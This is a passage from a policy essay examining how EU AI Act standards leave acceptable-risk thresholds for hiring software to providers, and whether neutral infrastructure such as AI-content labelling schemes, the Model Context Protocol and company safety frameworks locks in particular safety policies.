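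### From the AI Act to the courtroom

Seven decisions separate the legislature from an applicant whom the model turned away.

| Who decides | What they settle | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council, in the AI Act | Which uses to ban, which count as high-risk, and that risks to rights matter as well as risks to safety | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| The Commission, in its request to the standards bodies | Which topics the standards must cover | The content of each standard |
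| JTC 21, in its draft risk standard | That providers must write objective criteria for accepting a risk | The level of risk |
| The Commission, when it cites a standard | Whether the text fits the law and the request | The level of risk, if the standard leaves it open |
| The provider | The level of risk | Whether anyone else would accept that level |
| The auditor, if there is one | Whether the provider followed the standard | Whether the provider's level was right |
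| The court | Whether somebody broke the law in a particular case | Every case that nobody brings |

The legislature set the acceptable risk at zero for some uses of AI by banning them outright. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who makes that judgment.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023 and replaced the request in 2025, after the AI Act became law. It wanted the standards to help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the 2023 request listed ten subjects and did not expressly ask for a standard on fundamental rights, so the committee had to work rights into those ten. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, later opened an inquiry into the process.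 In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

JTC 21 has so far declined to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. Its draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, providers must establish objective criteria for accepting a risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the draft excludes risks to the organisation itself, but both let the firm set the threshold. The hiring model's maker could set a limit of five points or one, and either would be objective in that anyone could check the result against it.

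The committee may still change the draft. It finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). *AI Risk Management* (2026), the listing for the draft by the German standards body DIN, gives an enquiry period of 11 September to 11 November 2026.

If the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, the standard will carry the presumption of conformity. A maker that set its own limit and kept to it could then rely on the presumption for whatever part of Article 9 the standard covers.

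Few outsiders would see that limit before the model went on sale. The Act makes outside control compulsory only in very limited cases, according to *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Gornet and Maxwell add that providers of certain systems may skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. An outside assessor could fail a provider that had set no criteria, but would have no limit of their own to apply.

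A court may be able to find a model's errors unacceptable even if the model meets a harmonised standard. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because the rock contained pyrite. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. It also held that the presumption of fitness for use attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock had been fit to sell. By analogy, an applicant who sued an employer for discrimination might win even if the model's maker had followed every clause of a standard. The analogy is uncertain, because the case concerned a contract and an older law on building products. Courts also hear only from people who sue, and a rejected applicant rarely knows that a model made a mistake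 or how often it made the same mistake with other people.

### Why the committee stays general

In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), Mélanie Gornet studied how European AI ethics charters, the AI Act and technical standards fit together. She analysed 436 charters statistically to see which principles had spread everywhere and which only certain kinds of organisation used. She then examined the legal role of standards and interviewed experts on JTC 21 about how they draft and negotiate them.

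Her main finding is that many of the value choices end up in the standards, and that the standards bodies avoid the hard ones by keeping their texts general, so the texts repeat the charters. Suppose a charter calls for fair AI, the law turns fairness into a duty to manage risks to rights, and the standard tells the provider to consider fairness when managing risks. A hiring firm that read all three would still not know whether a two-point gap is fair.

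The interviews suggest that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. Gornet expected the committee's "AI trustworthiness framework", which she considered the main standard for complying with the Act, to largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

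Gornet finished the thesis in November 2024 and updated it in March 2025, well before the enquiry on the risk standard. The scope of prEN 18228 is therefore a fair test of her finding, and it fits. But caution is only one possible reason for leaving out a number. She also blames horizontality, the use of the same rules for very different systems, which Veale criticised too.

If the obstacle is that the standards apply across sectors, a committee writing a standard for hiring software alone should be able to agree on a limit, or at least on a short list of limits. If the experts are avoiding the value choice, they will leave the limit out of the hiring standard too. Gornet proposes standards for particular uses, and writing them would help show which explanation is right.

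Nottingham wanted contested choices to stay with legislators, but when the committee leaves the limit blank, the choice passes to the firm that sells the product. A defender of the committee could still cite Nottingham's argument about legitimacy, since a committee that stays general keeps within its authority, but the firm has no better claim to make the decision than the committee does.

### Whether a standard can certify respect for rights

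Since 1985, EU product law has generally set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. A manufacturer that meets the requirements puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it throughout the EU. Gornet and Maxwell note that before the AI Act nobody had used this system to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. The EU's 2012 standardisation regulation mentions health, safety and the environment among the things a technical specification can address, but not rights.

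They argue that standards cannot settle rights questions, because whether somebody has violated a right depends too much on context and only a court can decide it. A kettle with a badly insulated handle will burn a hand in any kitchen, so a laboratory can test one kettle for all buyers. Discrimination is harder to test for, because EU equality law lets an employer justify a practice that disadvantages one group if the practice serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A bank with a large recruitment department could easily reread the model's borderline rejections, so it would struggle to show that the two-point gap was necessary, while a charity with one part-time manager might succeed. The model and the gap are the same in both cases, and the model's maker cannot know in advance who will buy it.

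Safety also depends on context, and courts sometimes find fault with products that met a standard, so the difference between safety and rights is partly one of degree. The presumption of conformity also doesn't prove compliance, since an authority can rebut it. Gornet and Maxwell's argument works best against treating a CE mark as proof that a hiring system respects applicants' rights, and less well against using a standard as one piece of evidence. For example, a standard can specify how to measure a gap between groups, and a large gap is relevant to a discrimination case even though it does not decide it.

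The usual reply is that a standard can require good practice without certifying the outcome, and Gornet and Maxwell accept it. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on quality management for providers, *prEN 18286* (2025), gives examples of such practice. Providers can check the measures they take against risks to rights by consulting the people affected or groups that speak for them, testing in real conditions, having independent experts review the work, or consulting the public bodies that enforce rights. Any of these might reveal a problem the provider's own tests had missed, such as a model that marks people down for career breaks, and none requires the committee to choose a limit.

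This list appears in a note to the draft's definition of "verification", under which checks "can include" the four methods. The draft defines "can" as expressing a possibility. Its annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights is "informative", so it contains guidance and no requirements. These passages leave a provider free to consult nobody. The committee had a reason to be flexible, since a firm of five people cannot hold public consultations in every country where it sells. But the committee could have required every provider to use at least one of the four methods and record the result, which even a small firm could manage.

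### A clear text that does not interpret the law

The Commission could in principle demand a more definite text, but it describes its role narrowly. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce (European Commission, 2025). The Ombudsman asked how this statement fitted with *James Elliott Construction*, in which the Court of Justice relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of standards bodies.

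The European Commission said in February 2026 that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and that it helps the experts understand the AI Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard, and one of their main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not match the law. But it says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content if a standard meets the law's requirements and the committee followed the procedure.

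The European Commission will judge the finished texts against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. It is hard to write a clause on the hiring gap that meets all these criteria.

| Possible clause | Leaves no room for arbitrary choices? | Avoids interpreting or repeating the law? |
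|---|---|---|
| "The remaining gap shall be acceptable." | No | No, it repeats the Act |
| "The remaining gap shall not exceed two points." | Yes | Arguably not, because it decides what "acceptable" means |
| "The provider shall set a limit for the gap and meet it." | No, because the provider may pick any limit | Yes |
| "The provider shall test 1,000 qualified applicants from each group and report the gap." | Yes | Yes, but nobody learns whether the gap is acceptable |

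One text can therefore meet both demands on measurement, but has difficulty doing so on the threshold. The draft risk standard takes roughly the same approach as the third clause. An "objective" limit must be checkable, but it can still be generous.

A standards engineer could object that every useful product standard interprets the law a little. European toy standards, for example, define a choking hazard using a small cylinder, and a toy for babies fails if a part fits inside it. If that is allowed, the checklist must be aimed at something narrower, such as a committee redefining a legal term. A two-point limit might then pass, because harmonised standards are voluntary. The committee would be saying only that a gap of two points or less is enough to earn the presumption of conformity, and a provider with a larger gap could still try to justify it another way.

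That defence holds in theory, but Gornet and Maxwell explain that the other routes take so much more time and money that manufacturers rarely use them. A voluntary limit of two points would probably become the limit in practice, so the committee would have made the value choice whatever it called the clause.

The Commission has not always followed its checklist literally. Under another criterion, requirements should concern the product and not a firm's competence or resources. The October 2025 draft of the quality-management standard has clauses titled "Resources" and "Competence", and the Commission cited the finished standard a year later. It had little choice, because Article 17 of the Act requires a management system. The checklist can evidently give way when the law requires something that does not fit it, and the Act also requires a judgment about acceptable risk.

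Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, technical rules of its own that give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. This power is in tension with the Commission's claim that it must stay out of the content of standards. One ground for using it is that the available standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any common specifications but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It was also considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. A common specification that set a limit for hiring software would at least come from an institution that the European Parliament can question, but it would probably draw more lawsuits than a standard that leaves the limit to the maker.

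### Who sits on the committee

If experts are making value choices, it matters whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies and consultancies. The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025.

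These figures do not necessarily conflict. The campaigners classified people by where they came from, while the questionnaire covered the interests that experts in the working groups represented. A self-employed consultant could therefore count as a consultant in one and as an independent in the other. Of the 143 members, 55% is about 79, which leaves 64. If 16 of the 79 were consultants who called themselves independent, moving them to the other group would raise it from 64 to 80, or 56%.

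Uneven response rates could have the same effect. If half of the 79 answered the questionnaire (40) and four-fifths of the 64 did (51), the answers would again show 56% from outside industry, even if everyone described themselves accurately. To choose between the figures, readers would need to know how many experts replied. They would also need to know how many independents had corporate clients, which would be clear if consultants disclosed their clients, as Corporate Europe Observatory asked.

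The Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics on the experts' affiliations. On the committee's online platform, it can see only which national standards body appointed each expert.

Neither count measures influence. According to CEN and CENELEC, a European standard goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote by their members, which are national bodies, so the experts who draft the text do not cast the final votes. Within the drafting groups, an expert whose employer sends a team can read every document and attend every call, but both surveys count that expert as one person, the same as an academic who does the work in the evenings.

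Civil society has some formal power. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that writes the standards on risk and quality management. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to the quality-management standard from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but that money has to cover all their standards work, not only AI.

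The Commission defends industry's strong presence by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that firms are the main users of the standards. It also rejected a proposal to copy the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems, which is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but requiring members to publish them would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

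### What outsiders may read

CEN and CENELEC earn money by selling standards, and for years the public had no general right to read harmonised standards for free. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety and nickel in consumer products. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

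The ruling did not make committee proceedings public. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who else attended. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, so the public interest that the Court recognised does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

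Confidentiality may help experts to compromise, since someone from a software company can concede a point without the press reporting it. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has already rejected the alternatives. A reader of the draft risk standard can see that it sets no level of acceptable risk, but cannot look up whether anyone proposed one, who opposed it, or whether the opponent's employer sells hiring software. Readers also cannot easily tell whether objections changed anything between drafts.

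Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that its review of the standards before approval was meaningful and covered their substance. That is evidence against the view that the Commission approves whatever the committee sends. She still urged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to be more open about their procedures, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more transparency.

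The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and her finding concerned the Commission's conduct. She did not decide whether private bodies should make choices about fundamental rights, which is a question for the legislature.

### The first citation and the later deadlines

By then the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had already completed the process. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Any new transparency will come too late for that standard but could still help with the one on risk.

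EN 18286 serves the purpose for which the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001. Its October 2025 draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas ISO 9001, the general quality standard, also counts customers' expectations. The difference matters in hiring, where the customer is the employer rather than the applicant. A model that fills vacancies quickly might satisfy every employer even if it wrongly rejects some good applicants. Under the draft's definition, its quality would still be poor if it broke the Act's rules.

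That protects applicants only as far as the Act's rules go. The draft risk standard lets the maker set the limit, so a maker that chose five points could have an excellent quality system that always keeps the gap from going above five.

The delays in JTC 21 also affected rights. The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026. In February the Commission told the Ombudsman that the standards were late and that it was considering other ways to help providers comply. In July the legislature passed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for those uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

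Providers had a fair argument for the delay, since a small firm without a standard would have had to work out for itself what the Act required and then defend its answer. But the people whom the systems assess will wait 16 months longer for protection in hiring. Elected politicians and ministers made that choice in public, and anyone can find out how their representatives voted.

Legislators also showed that they can ban a use of AI outright when they agree to. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the same law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They did not ask a technical committee to decide how much of either would be acceptable. For hiring, they left the decision about acceptable risk where it was, and if the risk standard keeps its present scope, the maker of the model will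 decide by December 2027.

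## Does neutral infrastructure lock in a safety regime?

By December 2027, when the AI Act's duties reach hiring software, a maker may have built years of tests, contracts and staff training around a limit it chose itself. If a later Parliament wanted one limit for everybody, it would have to persuade an industry to redo that work. A standard that doesn't set a limit could therefore still make its early users' choices expensive to change.

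### How a worse scheme wins

The standard account of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Chance decides the early choices, for example when a dog runs into the road. Once enough drivers use one side, everyone else joins them, whether or not it is the better side. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that an economy can get stuck with an inefficient technology in the same way, and that the technology would be hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes and subsidies.

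Two schemes for labelling AI-generated pictures can replace the two sides of the road. Suppose a newcomer values the better scheme at 15 and the worse one at 10 before counting other users. Each existing user adds 0.1 to a scheme's value, because more software then reads its labels. With *b* users on the better scheme and *w* on the worse, the newcomer compares

15 + 0.1*b* with 10 + 0.1*w*

and picks the worse scheme whenever *w* − *b* is more than 50. If the worse scheme came out a year earlier and has 60 users while its rival has none, it offers the newcomer 16 and the rival offers 15. The newcomer joins the 60, and the next person has even more reason to do the same.

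The critical lead is the gap in quality divided by the value of one more user, or 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 users. It grows as other people's choices matter less to a newcomer. If one more user were worth only 0.001, the worse scheme would need a lead of 5,000.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains why people keep such a scheme after the original reasons for it have gone. Touch typing grew up around Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the 1880s. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because rearranging keys was cheaper than retraining people. David identifies three features that produce this result: parts that have to match, costs that fall as more people use the same system, and investments that are hard to undo. A labelling scheme can have all three. Labels have to match the software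 that reads them, and a newspaper cannot easily relabel its archive.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the best-known critics of this account. According to Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, their earlier critique of the keyboard story showed that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* argues more broadly that history can shape a result without making it wasteful. An arbitrary choice may do no harm, and a sensible choice may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They see a market failure only where people knew of a better option and could have reached it, and they think such cases are hard to find.

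If all 60 users moved to the better scheme, each would get about 21 instead of 16. Suppose moving takes 3 off what each user gets. Everyone would still be about 2 better off, but nobody goes first, because anyone who moved alone would get 15 and be left with 12. If moving takes off 7, they are right to stay, although their current scheme is still worse. Both cases count as lock-in in the sense used here, but somebody could improve matters only in the first.

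Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better product to pay early users to join, because it can charge later users more. Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies, which is closer to the case of an open standard. No firm could easily recover a subsidy to early users of an open standard, though a government might pay it for other reasons.

Puffert, who defends the importance of lock-in, replies that people seldom know in time which option is better. He adds that the critics' categories leave out who wins and who loses. This matters especially for safety rules, because the figures above include only the value to people who adopt a scheme and leave out photographers with old phones, whose unlabelled pictures start to look suspicious.

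### Mechanism, policy or gatekeeper

People who warn of lock-in do not always specify what is hard to leave. It could be the mechanism, such as a file format, the policy that people carry out with it, such as a rule that AI pictures need a visible label, or the gatekeeper that decides who may take part. One can change while another stays in place. For instance, C2PA has rewritten its specification and replaced its interim trust list, but it still runs the list.

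A neutral standard can fix any of these in place by several routes:

- Existing users attract new ones, as in the example. This route is weak for standards on safety or ethics, because AI products work without them. Roberts and Ziosi make this point when they write that AI is "not like a rail gauge".
- A law can refer to the standard, or regulators can treat following it as good evidence of compliance.
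- Large buyers can demand it from their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to matter less in AI than in retail, because developers sell general models to so many industries that few customers can dictate terms.
- WTO rules favour international standards, though countries may depart from one that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The Commission's refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests how much room they have. A small country that cannot write its own standard has less use for the exception.
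- One organisation can control a list or registry that everybody's software consults. This mainly protects the gatekeeper.

A standard can win because the law refers to it, even if a rival is better and has more users. Suppose regulators accept the worse labelling scheme as proof of compliance, which saves each firm 10 units of legal work. With equal numbers of users, the worse scheme now beats the better one by 5 units, and the better scheme wins only if it leads by more than 50 users. The EU's presumption of conformity gives this kind of advantage. Unlike typists' habits, it can be abolished by a legislature amending the law.

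### Three laws on marking AI content

The EU, California and China now have laws that require marks on AI-generated content, and those laws rely on similar techniques. If the techniques determined policy, the three laws should be much the same.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that machines can detect it. It also requires whoever publishes a deepfake, or certain AI-written text on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI made it. A voluntary code of practice, drawn up by independent experts, sets out the details (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Signatories will usually need to mark content in two ways, with signed and time-stamped metadata recording that AI produced the file and with an imperceptible watermark in the content itself (Wilson Sonsini, 2026, *EU Commission Publishes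 AI Transparency Code of Practice*). Free-form text cannot carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) doesn't need a watermark either.

More than 180 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice by the time enforcement of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance. A provider that uses a different method would then have to explain it to regulators who are used to the code.

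California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on the same day. It covers images, video and audio from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden mark and offer users a visible one. As Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains, they must also offer a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file. An amending law, AB 853, adds duties for large platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

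China's labelling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 have applied since September 2025. Under the standard, the text of a visible label on a picture must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, and the hidden metadata must have set fields for the provider and a content number. Platforms must read those fields and label a post as AI-generated if they find a declaration of AI origin. If the data are missing but the uploader declares that AI made the file, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they have neither but detect signs of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated.

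| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a mark | AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with visible disclosure for deepfakes and some published text | Images, audio and video from large providers, with a visible mark only if the user wants one | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, with a visible label where people might be misled |
| Whom or what the mark identifies | The AI origin of the file and the signer of the metadata | The provider, system, version and time, and later the camera | The provider, a content number and, where they add their details, the platform |
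| Who checks | The EU's AI Office, national authorities and, for EU institutions, the data protection supervisor | Anyone with the provider's tool, large platforms from 2027, and state and local government lawyers | Platforms, app stores and government agencies |

The laws differ most clearly in how they treat users. California prohibits the detection tool from revealing personal information it finds in a file. China lets a provider supply a copy without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Metadata can support either rule, so governments with very different attitudes to anonymity have used similar techniques without adopting each other's policies. This is fairly strong evidence against policy lock-in. The techniques have not fully converged either, because China prescribes its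 own metadata fields and a company that sells everywhere has to write more than one set.

All three laws do assume that the maker of an AI system should mark its output at the source. A government that preferred to punish deception however it was done, including with a misleading caption on a genuine photograph, would get little help from this infrastructure. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) predicts that the bill will allow large-scale classification of content "as either authentic or artificial". A real photograph edited with AI to remove a lamp post fits neither category well. If platforms build their displays around those two labels, the categories could outlast the law that prompted them.

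California's law may also entrench a gatekeeper. From 2027, the *California AI Transparency Act* requires large platforms to detect provenance data that follow "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards-setting body. C2PA's format is the obvious candidate, though the law leaves room for others. Platforms would not have to read a rival format until it was widely adopted, but creators have little reason to adopt a format that platforms do not read. As in the earlier example, even a better format could therefore never be widely adopted.

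Lawmakers can revise these rules, and California's were already considering changes when the act took effect. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes a pending bill, SB 1000, that would replace the detection tool with a different kind, drop the optional visible mark and let third parties supply compliant tools. Hardware will be slower to change. According to CalMatters, recording devices will have to offer a hidden mark that identifies the device and the time of capture, and embed it by default where feasible. People keep cameras for years, so many cameras would keep embedding that mark after a repeal.

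### Consent in the Model Context Protocol

Roberts and Ziosi saw little demand in 2025 for standards that connect AI systems to one another. AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, have since created a lot of demand. The leading standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. It specifies how an AI application requests data or actions from an outside service. A calendar company can write one MCP server, and every assistant that supports the protocol can use it.

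Under the principles in Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and an application must get consent before it runs any tool. But the *Specification* acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves consent screens to developers. The wording weakens the principles further, because words such as MUST bind developers only in capitals, and the principles on consent use a lower-case "must". The advice to build consent screens uses SHOULD. One assistant could therefore ask before every change to a calendar while another asks only once, and both would exchange messages with the calendar correctly.

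Mohiuddin's *MCP Security Considerations*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF in June 2026, goes further and states that the specification contains no binding security requirements. That is too sweeping for the specification's next revision, of July 2026, which requires applications to check which service issued a login code, if the service identifies itself, and forbids them to reuse credentials elsewhere. These rules protect accounts from impostors but do not determine how often an assistant must ask its user for permission.

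The protocol spread quickly. The project's own announcement, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), reported 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers in December 2025, with support in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog put monthly downloads at close to half a billion by July 2026. These figures overstate the number of people involved because automated systems account for many downloads. Still, a developer of a new assistant cannot easily ignore a protocol that its main competitors support.

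Wide adoption did not prevent the Model Context Protocol (MCP) from changing its core mechanism. Earlier versions kept a session open between application and server, but the July revision makes every request self-contained. The maintainers accepted that this would break existing software, and promised that in future they would keep any outdated feature for at least twelve months before removing it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dozens of alterations, none of them to the principles on consent.

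One change does make it easier for a server to ask users for confirmation. The server can now return a message requesting it, and the application tries again with the answer. Supabase, a database company whose server keeps no sessions, could not easily do this under the old design. It now plans to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The change made a cautious policy easier to implement relative to a permissive one, so *k*, as defined earlier, fell. The application's developer still decides what the user sees.

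In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic founded with Block and OpenAI. The foundation's governing board controls the budget and admits members and projects, but the existing maintainers kept control of MCP's technical direction. In February, Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, announced 97 new member companies in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026).

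This arrangement protects the protocol from a takeover by its largest sponsors, but it leaves MCP with a small group of gatekeepers. In July, these gatekeepers showed that they can change a great deal when the companies that run servers want it. Users who want compulsory consent have no comparable way to apply pressure. The law may not fill the gap either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act does not necessarily class agents as high-risk, and that its reliance on standards and codes leaves providers wide discretion.

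In February 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, launched an initiative on standards for agents, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. In a concept paper that month, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do, and named MCP among the standards it might draw on. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but federal agencies often follow it when they buy software. If a future guide built on MCP and added a minimum rule on consent, federal procurement would strengthen MCP's position and settle part of the policy that the protocol's writers left open.

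### Frameworks without thresholds

Roberts and Ziosi advise standards bodies to avoid "leading-edge" questions about frontier AI (the most capable models), such as how to test for a newly discovered danger. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and some leading developers, including OpenAI, hardly take part. They think standards bodies should write management procedures for well-understood problems and leave detailed specifications to faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes.

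This division of labour is sensible for test methods, which experts can improve every few months, but riskier for thresholds. A procedure would require a developer to have a safety framework. An industry consortium might then suggest what level of danger should trigger action, and its members would be the companies that have to follow that threshold.

Suppose three developers test whether their models help novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. In each case 10% of novices succeed without the model and 16% succeed with it.

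| Developer | Its own threshold for withholding a model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Success rises by more than 5 percentage points | Withhold |
| B | Success doubles | Release |
| C | Most novices succeed | Release |

All three developers would meet a standard that requires only a written framework. Developer A loses sales to B and C, so it has a reason to relax its threshold at the next revision. A new company that needs a framework will probably copy an existing one, and if it wants customers soon, it will not copy A's. If a court later asks what a reasonable developer would have done, B and C can each cite the other's framework as evidence that their own was reasonable.

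Company-set thresholds are already the norm in that laws now call for them. Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the risks they would consider intolerable. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to assess catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to define their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk. In both places, lawmakers and regulators adopted the industry's format and let the companies set the thresholds.

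This is not lock-in yet. A legislature that wanted to apply developer A's limit to everyone could keep the framework requirement and add a single number, and published thresholds would help it choose one. SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public can notice when A relaxes its limit. Changes to the tests are a bigger obstacle. A limit of five percentage points means little if next year's test uses harder tasks or more skilled volunteers, and lawmakers who know this may keep deferring to companies long after the technical reason for doing so has weakened.

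Arthur's model fits this case badly, because developer A gains very little when B adopts the same threshold. Competition and legal deference sustain the pattern here, as users do in the labelling example. A law that applied to all the competitors at once could therefore undo the pattern more easily than it could replace a railway gauge.

### Do Not Track and its successor

Many neutral standards never lock anything in. PICS faded because few people labelled their pages, and Do Not Track failed even though every major browser offered it by the end of 2012. Microsoft switched it on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers objected that a default did not express anybody's choice. In 2013 California required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. Apple removed the setting from Safari in 2019, and Mozilla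 removed it from Firefox in 2025.

Do Not Track failed partly because new users gave websites no reason to obey it, whereas each new user of a labelling scheme gives developers more reason to make software that reads the labels. Each additional Do Not Track user added almost no value to the standard, so no lead in adoption could have locked it in.

A successor, Global Privacy Control, uses almost the same mechanism, in which the browser sends a short signal with each page request. This time the signal has legal force, because California's privacy rules require businesses to treat it as a request not to sell or share a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to honour such signals. The contrast suggests that the law, rather than the signal's format, set the policy.

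Websites ignored Do Not Track from the start, so its failure does not show how hard it would be to abandon a widely obeyed signal. MCP's redesign is better evidence on that question, although its users changed the protocol together rather than leaving it for another.

### Evidence that would settle it

In a reply to his critics, David conceded that judging the economic importance of such histories raises difficult questions about what would have happened otherwise. A convincing case for lock-in therefore needs a comparison with the alternatives as well as a record of long use.

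To test for lock-in, researchers could ask developers which of two labelling formats they would choose if both had the same number of users, then observe which one they adopt. If most prefer the rival but adopt the incumbent, the next step is to estimate what it would cost for them to switch together, which would distinguish the case where switching costs 3 from the case where it costs 7.

The best evidence that a policy is locked in would come from a government that tried to change its rule. If California stopped requiring cameras to offer a mark naming the device, but manufacturers kept it on by default because platforms expected it, the infrastructure would have preserved a policy that lawmakers had abandoned. For frontier models, a regulator would be describing lock-in if it explained that it had rejected a stricter threshold because companies had organised themselves around looser ones.

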